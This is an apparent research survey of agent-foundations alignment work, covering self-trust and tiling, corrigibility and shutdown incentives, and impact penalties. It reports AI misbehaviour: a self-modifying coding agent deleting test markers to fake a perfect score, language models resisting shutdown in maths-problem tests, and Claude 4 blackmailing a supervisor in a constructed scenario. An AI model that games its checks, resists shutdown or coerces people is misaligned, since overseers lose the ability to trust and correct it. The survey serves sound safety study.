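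The agent at the power station now approves an action if it can prove that the station will be safe for the next κ steps. Its successor uses the same rule and the same theory. The parent can conclude from the successor's proof of safety for κ steps only that the station will be safe for κ − 1 steps after the handover. But the parent controls the step before the handover, and if it can prove that this step is safe, it has proved safety for all κ steps. It can then approve the successor, which can approve its own successor in the same way, and their theories never get weaker.

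The rule also prevents procrastination. If the agent must prove that it will press the button within κ steps, the proof has to cover κ = 0, so the agent presses the button at once. But the agent can't reason about goals without a deadline. A person who follows the argument about κ can see that the station will be safe for any number of steps, but the agent can't prove this.

Another approach replaces proof with probability. In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved that a reasoner can have coherent probabilities and also know them to any desired precision, though not exactly. If its probability for a claim is strictly between 0.7 and 0.8, it is certain that the probability is in that range. It gives the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below one half" a probability of exactly one half, but can't rule out that the true figure is slightly lower.

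No computer can calculate such probabilities, and they do not remove every paradox. Soares and Fallenstein reported that many of the obstacles from Gödel's work carry over straightforwardly to early probabilistic logics. Fallenstein showed in 2014 that the procrastination paradox was one of these obstacles.

### Trust in one's own later beliefs

Logical induction, which assigns market prices to mathematical claims, provides a form of self-trust that a program can compute. Garrabrant and his co-authors proved that a logical inductor comes to trust its own later probabilities. For a later day m and a probability p, the theorem says roughly that

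Pₙ(φ | Pₘ(φ) > p) ≥ p

with an error that vanishes as n grows. If the market on day n supposes that it will later price φ above 80 cents, it must now value φ at 80 cents or more on that supposition. If it valued φ at only 70 cents, a trader could buy at 70 and sell at over 80 whenever the supposition came true.

The exact theorem uses a slightly blurred threshold because a sharp one, like sharp trading orders, would cause problems with sentences about the market's own prices.

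Unlike a proof-based agent, a logical inductor can trust its later conclusions without knowing the reasons for them, so the theorem is consistent with the Vingean principle. But the theorem covers only the same inductor after more computation, and a successor might be a different program with different methods.

Trusting a successor's beliefs is also not enough to justify trusting its decisions. In counterfactual mugging, an agent fully trusts its later self to see that the coin has landed tails, but doesn't want it to refuse to pay because of this. A successor may also have accurate beliefs but the wrong goals.

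Even if a successor shares its parent's goals, the parent has to compare it with the others it could have built. A market learns from claims that are eventually settled, but nothing settles what an unbuilt successor would have done. Decision theory has the same problem with untaken actions, and the self-trust theorem does not solve it.

### Reflection in a theorem prover

MIRI also tried to put a limited form of self-trust into working software. Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar's *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015) implemented a principle of the form "if φ is provable, then φ" in the proof checker HOL. HOL can't prove its own soundness, so they assumed a *large cardinal*, an infinite set so big that the usual axioms can't prove it exists. This let them build a model of HOL inside HOL and show that whatever HOL proves is true in the model. With an infinite series of such assumptions,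 they extended the method to *model polymorphism*, which is related to the κ method that Fallenstein had proposed for systems that replace themselves.

One of Open Philanthropy's outside reviewers pointed out the paper's two most important gaps. The paper used self-updating programs as its motivation but did not verify one, and it did not seem to include a program for checking proofs written inside HOL, which such an application would need. The reviewer called the project high-risk and high-reward, and warned that the method might fail at scale in ways that were hard to predict.

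Soares agreed with this overview. He told Open Philanthropy in September 2016 that Kumar was leading a follow-on project, with support from the Future of Life Institute, but that it had been "slow going" because HOL needed more development. An intern was working on similar ideas in another kind of formal language. Soares wanted to expose gaps in the theory by coding it, and to encourage specialists in program verification to make tools for systems that change over time. He said that building practical AI systems out of theorem provers was "in no way the goal".

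The HOL work shows that the logic is correct given the extra axioms. It provides no evidence that a self-modifying program could find the proofs it needs.

### An attempt to repair the logic of belief

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, looked for logics of knowledge and belief in which Löb's theorem does not hold. The theorem's proof uses a self-referential sentence and three assumptions about the agent: it can draw inferences from its beliefs, it believes every theorem of the logic, and when it believes something, it also believes that it believes it (*positive introspection*). The most common logic of belief makes these three assumptions and also requires that the agent never believe a contradiction. Ahrenbach shows that these four requirements conflict if the agent can also form self-referential sentences.

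His remedy is to give up positive introspection, the principle that an agent that believes a claim also believes that it believes it. In his main logic, an agent that believes a claim must only consider it possible that it knows the claim. This could suit a person with limited self-knowledge, but it doesn't help the agents that MIRI studied, because any theory with enough arithmetic for Löb's theorem has the corresponding property that if it proves a claim, it also proves that it proves the claim.

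The remedy also fails for knowledge if, as Ahrenbach assumes, agents can form self-referential sentences. His logics keep the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, and the rule that it knows every theorem. Let L be the sentence "the agent does not know L". If the agent knew L, L would be true, so the agent would not know it. The agent therefore does not know L. This proves L, so L is a theorem and the agent knows it, which is a contradiction. The argument doesn't use positive introspection, so removing that property can't prevent the contradiction. Richard Montague published a general result of this kind in 1963.

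### Tiling

Abram Demski has worked on trust between agents more persistently than anyone else since MIRI closed its agent foundations team. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024), he describes the "Tiling Agents program" as his main research. A property *tiles* if an agent that has it is not motivated to change it over time, so that it repeats from one version of the agent to the next. Demski wanted to find conditions under which AI systems would preserve their own safety properties, and conditions under which people could justifiably trust AI systems. When he wrote the post, he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not secured funding.

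Demski and colleagues' 2025 paper on updateless agents, *Understanding Trust*, says that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that any agent that reasons this way tiles.

Their simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its entire policy at once. It assumes the world is *fair*, meaning the agent's results depend only on how it behaves. For every policy that includes self-modification, there is another that leads to the same behaviour without it, so self-modification is never strictly better. Demski and his co-authors found this unsatisfying, because an agent that has already chosen every future action doesn't need to trust anyone.

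They then considered an agent that chooses one action at a time, which can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and otherwise nothing. If it thinks its other self will press red with probability q, pressing red is worth 5q dollars and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q) dollars. It presses red whenever q is above two thirds, and would do better if it could modify itself to press green.

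The main theorem therefore needs several assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes the agent's response to exactly one observation, and can't force a further self-modification.
- Modifying a response has the same value as choosing that response without being forced to.
- The agent is certain that its later choices will fit well with its current one, which excludes the problem with the buttons.
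- The agent knows that it will follow its decision rule, though not what the rule will recommend.
- The agent expects its later choice to be at least as good as the best choice it could specify now.

Under these assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. As the Vingean principle requires, it reaches this conclusion by reasoning about its decision rule, without predicting its actions.

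The result depends heavily on the last assumption. The paper compares it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what the move is, and calls it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". A realistic agent would have only a rough estimate. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated set of notes, if the estimate is too low by at most ε, a self-modification can seem better by at most ε. The error does not grow during the proof, but an agent would still have to reduce it towards zero by learning, for every possible self-modification at once. The notes do not show that any agent can do this.

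Demski and his co-authors explain why logical induction, which seems a natural source of such estimates, isn't yet enough. An updateless agent needs probabilities for everything it might observe. If the agent learns by thinking, an observation has to include its full set of beliefs, and a sentence listing all of a logical inductor's current probabilities is far longer than any sentence the inductor has assigned a probability to. Sam Eisenstat proposed a modified inductor that extends its probabilities to these long sentences. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport conjecture that this inductor and some further conditions would give a better theorem, though still a "woefully unrealistic" one.

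### Trust by testing

AI systems now help build their successors without proving anything about them. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* describes language models that train on data they generated and rewrite the software they act through. It cites an essay in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, traces a progression from people writing all the code, before 2023, to agents delegating work to other agents.

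The change from proof to testing is clearest in two designs for self-modifying programs. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). Their system lets a coding agent edit its own software, tests each new version on programming tasks, and archives the working versions for further changes. Over many rounds, the agent's success rate on one benchmark rose from 20% to 50%.

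The language model inside the agent and the procedure for selecting and testing versions stayed the same throughout. Keeping that procedure fixed avoids the Löbian obstacle, because no version has to approve a replacement for it. But the method is only as reliable as its tests. In a separate experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried to stop the agent from falsely claiming to have used its tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect false claims.

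Test results may also become less informative as a system changes. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues on a conflict between self-modification and learning. If a system can expand what it can represent without limit, a finite number of corrections may no longer be enough for it to learn how to behave in new cases. For the same reason, good behaviour on a finite set of tests would be weaker evidence about its behaviour in other situations.

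The original problem returns if a system can revise the judge. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from October 2026, warns that a revised improvement mechanism may relax its own criteria for accepting changes, so any guarantee about the old mechanism needs checking again. The survey cites experiments in which tests became less valid as systems and tests developed together, and others in which alignment shifted over a limited series of updates. It mentions MIRI's work on tiling and Vingean reflection alongside these experiments, and calls it an open question how safety requirements would survive longer series of revisions.

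Unlike the proof-based approach, testing can detect a faulty successor even if nobody has a theory of how it reasons. But tests give no assurance about a successor that can recognize a test, or that meets situations its testers did not imagine. Human review adds an outside check, but once reviewers can't follow the system's reasoning, they face the same problem as a parent agent judging a smarter successor.

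### Verdict

Vingean reflection is *partly answered*. Logical inductors come to trust their own later beliefs, and the 2025 tiling theorem covers decisions if the agent can already estimate how good its future choices will be. No result shows how an agent could get such estimates for a successor that reasons differently. Work on the question has *continued*, mainly by Demski. Developers of self-improving language models face the same question but have mostly studied it through experiments.

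The Löbian obstacle is also *partly answered*. Parametric polymorphism lets proof-based agents approve an unlimited series of successors that use the same theory, as long as their goals have a deadline. Researchers have *reformulated* the question in terms of probabilistic trust, where Löb's theorem does not apply. This removes the original obstacle but leaves the harder task of finding good evidence that a successor is trustworthy.

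## Corrigibility and the incentive to resist correction

If developers can't verify a system's reasoning before they run it, they need to be able to correct the system afterwards. They can stop an ordinary program and edit its code. But Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that a superintelligent system could acquire new hardware, alter its own software or create other agents, so its programmers might not be able to control it. Soares and Fallenstein wanted agents to be corrigible, meaning that they accept correction even when they could prevent it.

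The question in the 2014 box on corrigibility is what sort of reasoning can reflect that an agent is incomplete and may be flawed in dangerous ways. The question in the box on utility indifference is narrower. It is whether anyone can specify a utility function whose maximizers switch preferences on demand, with no incentive to cause or prevent the switch. The 2016 problem of averting instrumental incentives is broader and also covers incentives to deceive operators and compete for resources.

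Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied a small version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. They wanted a utility function that meets five conditions:

- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
- It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
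- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues also wanted to remove the bad incentives, not just outweigh them. A designer could add a penalty for deceiving the programmers, but an agent that still stood to gain from misleading them would look for ways to do so that fell outside the definition of "deception". They thought it unwise to run an agent that would search for such ways, even if the designers expected the search to fail.

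### Why most goals favour survival

In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that an agent with almost any goal has reason to protect the goal from change, avoid destruction, use resources efficiently, acquire more of them and improve its own thinking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes Stuart Russell's short version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Nick Bostrom called the general claim *instrumental convergence*. There are exceptions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes an agent that wants to change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because other agents may then treat it differently.

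Alexander Turner and colleagues published a mathematical version in 2021. Suppose an agent that cares about the distant future can shut down, or stay on and settle permanently in any of three other states. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so staying on is better in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, for most ways of rearranging the rewards, actions that keep more options open are at least as likely to be optimal.

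Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the result depends on how one counts the states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with ten harmless ones, in which the agent only counts sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave them. The best reward then falls in the harmless region in 10 cases out of 13. If a sensible agent would treat all ten states as much the same, counting states is not a good guide to its behaviour. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on its own values, regardless of what it would do if someone rearranged them.

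In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to apply this counting of reward functions to trained agents. They assumed that training determines an agent's behaviour only in the situations it covers, and that the agent is equally likely to learn any reward function consistent with that behaviour. In a new situation, each reward function that favours shutdown then has a counterpart, with two rewards swapped, that favours staying on. If the agent could return indefinitely to any of nine other states, the probability that it would favour shutdown is at most about one in ten.

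The assumption of equal likelihood is hard to defend for current models. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares it to supposing that someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes has learned nothing about whether to steal an albino snake. Trained models respond, though imperfectly, to features that new situations share with familiar ones.

An agent can also value several things at once. Thorstad, for example, would find money useful for many of his goals but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that there is some truth in instrumental convergence, but finds that an agent's options often can't be ranked by how much power they give without knowing its goals. Instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute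 power. Dmitri Gallow also found a bias towards keeping options open, but argued that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concedes that knowing the direction of such a bias but not its size is enough to show that an agent has an incentive, but not to predict what it will do.

These criticisms weaken the case that advanced AI will probably resist shutdown with catastrophic results. They have less bearing on the problems on MIRI's lists, which are about removing an incentive to resist, however strong it is.

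### The shutdown problem in numbers

Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to an agent, and there is an even chance that its programmers will press the shutdown button. The agent can block the button, but the effort would reduce the value of normal operation to 9. It can also make sure that someone presses the button.

| Value of shutdown | Leave the button alone | Block it | Cause a press | What the agent does |
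|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 9 | 1 | Guards the button |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | 20 | Gets the button pressed |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 | Has nothing to gain by interfering |

Soares and colleagues proved that, whatever an agent loses by interfering with its shutdown button, it will block the button if it values shutdown little enough and try to get it pressed if it values shutdown highly enough. An agent that wanted the button pressed but couldn't reach it might deliberately cause harm so that its programmers would press it.

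Setting the value of shutdown to 10 works only while normal operation is also worth 10. If the agent's prospects improve to 100, it has a reason to guard the button again. Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference technique adjusts the value of shutdown as prospects change. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent gets the normal utility U_N if nobody presses the button, and U_S + f(a) if someone does. Here U_S is the utility of shutting down, and the correction after action a is

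f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

If normal operation is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 1, the correction is 9, so the agent gets 10 whether or not someone presses the button. If normal operation becomes worth 100, the correction rises to 99. The agent therefore gains nothing by changing the probability of a press. It still shuts down if someone presses the button, because the correction is the same for all its final actions and doesn't affect which one it prefers.

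### What the correction breaks

An agent with this utility function has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software for heavy construction machinery, and making the machines obey the shutdown signal would lower its utility by 0.01. If it does so, its utility is 9.99 whether or not the button is pressed. If it doesn't, its utility is 10 in either case, because the correction fully offsets the loss from a bad shutdown. It therefore leaves the machines uncontrollable, however dangerous that is. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* observes that the agent behaves as if the probability of a press were zero. It would accept an update that deleted the button's code as unused.

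The correction can also give the agent a reason to press the button. Suppose the agent will get a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it doesn't interfere, its expected utility is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. The correction makes the case where the button is pressed worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm to raise its expected utility from 5 to 10.

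Soares and colleagues suspected that counterfactual reasoning could fix this. The correction would depend on what the agent would have received from the same coin toss if nobody had pressed the button. After tails it would have received nothing, so the arm would no longer benefit the agent. In 2021 Tom Everitt and colleagues showed that indifference methods can remove an agent's incentive to control its instructions when someone has specified which events cause which. The method runs into the unsolved problems of decision theory when the agent has to work out such counterfactuals itself.

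Even a perfect correction of this kind wouldn't make the agent maintain its button. The definition in *Utility indifference*, an entry in the online alignment reference Arbital, requires the agent to want to preserve the button, in line with the stricter conditions that Taylor and colleagues set in 2016.

Laurent Orseau and Armstrong studied a related problem in 2016, for agents that learn while people interrupt them. Suppose a robot can sort boxes indoors or fetch them from outside, and people carry it back in whenever it rains. It may learn to stay indoors because the interruptions make outdoor work less rewarding. Orseau and Armstrong called an agent *safely interruptible* if it learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions. They proved that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that judges an action by the best that could follow it, has this property under suitable conditions.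 They also proved that Sarsa, which judges an action by what actually follows, can be given the property with a small change. However, safe interruptibility doesn't give an agent any reason to keep interruptions possible.

### Deferring to someone who knows better

In an assistance game, a machine tries to satisfy human preferences it doesn't know. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a simple one, the *off-switch game*, in 2017. A robot is considering an action worth either 10 or −10 to a person. The person knows which, while the robot assigns a 60% probability to 10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot proposes the action and lets the person decide whether to switch it off, the expected value is 6, because the person allows the action only if it is worth 10. The robot therefore has an incentive to let the person control the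 switch.

This result depends on how sure the robot is of the action and how reliable the person is. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot waits if the person errs less than 40% of the time. A robot that is 99% sure of the action values acting at 9.8 and waiting at 9.9 − 10e, so it overrides the person if they err more than 1% of the time.

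Taylor and colleagues argued that uncertainty about goals only counteracts the incentive to resist correction, which returns as soon as the system is confidently wrong. For example, a system might become certain that people care only about pleasure, and collect resources to put as many of them as possible on opiates. It would then expect any attempt to switch it off to be a mistake. Correction matters most in such cases, because the fault lies in how the system learns what people want.

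The robot and the person may also have different information. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* cites a 2025 result by Garber and colleagues that giving the person more information, or the robot less, can make the robot less willing to wait.

### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Elliott Thornley published a more general theorem about shutdown buttons in 2024. He made six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it cares about tampering with the button only for the results. Under these assumptions, an agent reliably prevents the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects from staying on, and reliably causes a press if it prefers what it expects from shutdown.

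Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it finds on a walk but drops it when he asks. A request also gives an agent evidence that continuing would do harm, and an agent that respects people's wishes will care whether it has ignored a request. This is a good answer for agents that already give enough weight to people's wishes and judgment, but it doesn't show how to correct an agent that doesn't, which is the harder part of the original problem.

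Thornley himself proposes removing the preference. His agents prefer one outcome to another only if both last equally long. Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. Suppose an agent has no preference between collecting one coin in a short run and three coins in a long run. If it were indifferent, adding a fourth coin to the long run would make it prefer the long run. An agent with *incomplete preferences* still has no preference between the short run and the long one, although it prefers four coins to three in runs of the same length. Offering it more for staying on therefore gives it no reason to resist shutdown.

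Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues tested the idea in 2026 by training agents in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the run longer. They measured *neutrality*, which is highest when the agent chooses each available run length equally often, and *usefulness*, the share of available coins it collects given the length it chose. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

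Thorstad points out that an agent can score perfectly on this measure of usefulness and still collect much less than it could have. Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run offers ten. An ordinary agent always extends the run and collects ten. A neutral agent extends it half the time and collects 5.5 on average, but still gets the maximum usefulness score. Some of this loss is deliberate, because an agent that always chooses the longer run always postpones its own shutdown. But the same neutrality would be a serious drawback in a system whose users want it to keep running until a long job is done.

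### Corrigibility as the main goal

In 2024 Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, proposed making corrigibility an agent's only goal. The agent would carry out tasks only because its *principal*, the person it serves, wanted them done, so it would have no separate goal that correction could threaten. Harms hoped that an almost corrigible agent would help its principal find and fix its remaining flaws. This works only if the flaws don't affect its willingness to help. An agent with no other values would also serve a malicious principal as readily as a good one.

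Aran Nayebi's 2025 proposal keeps the task as an objective but ranks it last of five, after deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth and having little impact. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of the five, with weights far enough apart that no gain on the task can justify violating the other objectives.

For example, if the task is worth between −10 and 10, the weights might be 340, 230, 220, 210 and 1. Acting without permission changes the deference score from 1 to −1, which lowers the agent's total score by 680. The largest gains in truthfulness, low impact and task performance add up to 440 + 210 + 20 = 670, so the agent always asks first. Nayebi calls this the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game, and extends it to many rounds of play and to learned objectives. When the objectives are learned imperfectly, the theorem limits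 the probability of a violation based on the size of the errors in learning and planning.

The proof assumes some of what Soares and colleagues found difficult. Nayebi defines creating another agent so that the new agent inherits the five objectives, whereas Soares and colleagues were trying to give an agent a reason to pass them on. The scores for truthfulness and impact also rely on formal definitions that a more capable agent might satisfy in unintended ways, which was their objection to penalties. Nayebi acknowledges that the framework isn't ready to use with current language models. He also proves that no program can determine, for every agent that an attacker has modified, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, although a program can check its behaviour over a limited number of steps.

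Nayebi argues that no single reward function can meet all five conditions in every environment of a certain kind. This doesn't mean that the answer to the question in the box on utility indifference is no. His argument assumes that shutdown gives no reward, that some catastrophic states give a positive reward, and that the agent can tamper with its reward to get even more. Nayebi's own agent also maximizes a single number, the weighted sum, but calculates it differently.

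### How language models respond to shutdown

Language models have no explicit utility function to analyse, so researchers test what they do when a shutdown would interrupt their work. The most comprehensive study that Thorstad found is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer later problems. Three models released in 2025, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

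Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. An explicit instruction to comply with shutdown requests lowered it to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Specifying that shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%, and giving shutdown priority over every other instruction lowered it to 2%.

Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three models exactly how to comply, which eliminated the resistance. Telling the models that a more capable system would replace them also eliminated it. Thorstad concludes that the original results show little about cases where a shutdown request and its reasons are clear. He adds that the task involved no serious harm, that this was one study of one task, and that most of the persistent resistance came from a single model.

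A confused model and a model that protects its task can behave the same way in this test. In the first condition, the models had instructions to finish the problems but none to put shutdown first. Continuing was consistent with those instructions, but instrumental convergence also predicts it for an agent whose goal is to finish. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that this argument doesn't require a wish to live, because being disabled would stop a system from making progress on almost any objective.

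Confusion is a less natural explanation for Claude 4's behavior in an experiment that Anthropic reported in 2025. The model read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. This shows that a model can resist shutdown in a constructed scenario, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

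### Whether trained obedience is enough

A model that complies in every test may have no incentive to resist correction, or it may have learned to comply only in situations like the tests. Soares and colleagues wanted to rule out the second possibility. They compared adding restraints to a system with bad incentives to installing a cooling element in a toaster that burns bread. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that if power-seeking often leads to rewarded results, punishing the cases people notice during training could teach a system to seek power discreetly.

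The distinction between obedience and incentives is less clear for a language model than for a utility maximizer. If training makes compliance one of the model's own goals, compliance doesn't have to restrain some other, fixed goal. Thorstad's evidence that models can generalize moral judgments to new cases makes this possibility more plausible than it was in 2014. It would answer the problem if researchers could show that the disposition to comply survives in situations unlike training and that a model would preserve it in the systems it helps build, but the shutdown tests don't measure either of these.

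### Verdict

The problem of corrigibility is *partly answered*. The off-switch game describes an agent that accepts correction because it may be wrong, but this reasoning fails when the agent is wrongly confident about what people want. Work on the problem has *continued*, and Nayebi still uses the five conditions from 2015 as his standard.

Utility indifference is *partly answered*. Armstrong's correction removes the simplest incentives to block or press the shutdown button, and causal versions remove more when someone specifies the causes and effects. Nobody has found a utility function that removes these incentives for agents in general, or proved that none exists. Researchers have *reformulated* the question as a search for incomplete preferences or ranked objectives that make an agent accept shutdown.

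The problem of averting instrumental incentives is also *partly answered*, because the results on shutdown don't extend to incentives to acquire resources or deceive people. The problem has largely been *absorbed into machine learning*, where researchers train agents to accept shutdown and measure how often language models resist it.

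## Low impact and mild optimization

An agent that accepts correction can still do irreversible damage before anyone corrects it. Both agendas therefore included research on limiting the harm from a slightly wrong goal. Domesticity and impact measures are meant to limit what an agent changes in the world, and mild optimization is meant to limit how hard the agent searches for a better plan.

In the 2016 talk that MIRI published, a robot has a 99.9% chance of getting a sandwich into a room if it simply makes one. It could raise this to 99.9999% by preventing people from switching it off. An impact penalty would count this interference against the plan. A mild optimizer would stop looking for better plans once it had one that works 99.9% of the time.

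Neither limit replaces the other. A mild optimizer may settle on a drastic plan if it finds that plan first. An agent with an impact penalty still searches as hard as it can, but for plans with a low measured impact. Taylor and colleagues imagined such an agent using every resource it has to keep bystanders from noticing it.

### The house that nobody may enter

The case for penalizing impact in general is that a random change to the world is more likely to be very bad than very good. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argues that this is because the world is already fairly well suited to people. But no agent can avoid affecting the world altogether. Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that an agent's memory is physical, and that its behaviour influences its programmers, who influence the world in chaotic ways.

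Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein suggested measuring an agent's impact by summarizing the world in a few key features and comparing how they would differ between the agent acting and doing nothing. Taylor and colleagues objected that this comparison can't separate intended effects from side effects. If an agent builds someone a house, the owner will live there for years, which may change the owner's career and the local economy. These changes all count as impact, so the agent can lower its impact score by building the house and keeping the owner out.

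They suggested exempting the effects of the completed house from the penalty. This would exempt the owner's new life there, but also the collapse of a badly designed house. It would not exempt spending money on materials, a harmless part of the job.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured impact by what the agent makes harder to reach. If s is the present state and s′ is a baseline state for comparison, the penalty is

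d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all |S| states x. R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x, and 0 if it can't. In a discounted version, R decreases as the path from s to x gets longer. Suppose there are 100 states, and that pushing a box into a corner puts 40 of them permanently out of reach, while pushing it aside puts 10 out of reach. The penalties are 0.4 and 0.1, so the agent pushes the box aside. A simpler penalty that only checks whether the agent can return to the baseline would be the same for both pushes.

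The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula.

| Baseline | Present state compared with | Incentive it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Prevent changes that others cause. The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt before a diner can eat it. |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Undo the task. The agent saves a vase from falling off a belt, collects its reward and puts the vase back. |
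| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Neither of these |

Krakovna and colleagues tested these designs in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. Relative reachability with the stepwise baseline led to near-optimal behaviour in the sushi, vase and box tests. The method requires computing how reachable every state is from every other, which takes a million comparisons for a world with a thousand states, so they did not consider the exact version practical beyond gridworlds.

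### Attainable utility preservation

A related penalty concerns goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, gave the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the value that the agent could still achieve on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The agent maximizes

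R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where R is the reward for the task and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose an agent that does nothing could achieve 10 on one auxiliary goal and 6 on another, and that some action changes these to 4 and 7. The total change is 7 out of 16, or 0.44. With λ at 0.67, the action costs the agent 0.29.

The penalty covers gains as well as losses because an agent that disables its off switch can achieve more on nearly every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. The drawback is that the penalty also applies to changes that improve matters.

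The auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues found that five random goals were enough to prevent side effects in one gridworld, apparently because an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many others. Their full method achieved the best possible outcome in all five gridworlds, while relative reachability did so in three. They expected relative reachability to pass all five if it used the stepwise baseline and penalized gains. The comparison is therefore better evidence for those two design choices than for measuring goals instead of states.

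*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a much harder test, the game from *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019). In the game, patterns of living cells grow and die by simple rules, and there are billions of possible states. The agent earned reward for creating or removing certain cells, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green cells that did not affect its reward. A neural network trained on random exploration supplied a single auxiliary goal.

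| Task | Side effects, compared with an agent without the penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create cells, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

These results are encouraging but uneven. A crude penalty for any change from the starting state caused fewer side effects in two of the tasks, but the agent usually earned no reward in the task with randomly appearing cells. The researchers also tested the agents on the same levels used for training. When λ was high enough, the agent stopped moving.

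### What an impact penalty leaves out

The baselines assume that doing nothing is safe. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gave the example of an agent driving on a highway, where doing nothing probably leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues had also noticed that if inaction would wreck the car anyway, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in it.

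The stepwise baseline also removes some good incentives. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty. Lindner and colleagues concluded that a good baseline would have to let agents undo side effects but not the task itself, and that no existing baseline did.

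The house-builder also remains a problem. To catch delayed effects, the stepwise methods simulate what would follow if the agent did nothing after its latest action. The step that makes the house habitable then counts as the cause of whatever the owner does there. If the owner's actions change what the agent could later reach or achieve, the agent can reduce its penalty by building the house without a door.

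The size of an impact is also a poor measure of its harm. Lindner and colleagues described a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of its waste. The controller may choose a reaction that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Designers can correct this by choosing auxiliary goals that reflect what people value, but this requires them to specify those values, which the penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

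The most serious objection for MIRI's purposes is that the method may get worse as agents improve. In a chaotic world almost any movement eventually changes the weather. An agent that can predict this will find that all its actions have a large impact, so it will either do nothing or need a penalty too weak to prevent real damage. Lowering the penalty weight λ step by step until the agent becomes useful is unsafe, because one step may take the agent from inaction to dangerous behaviour.

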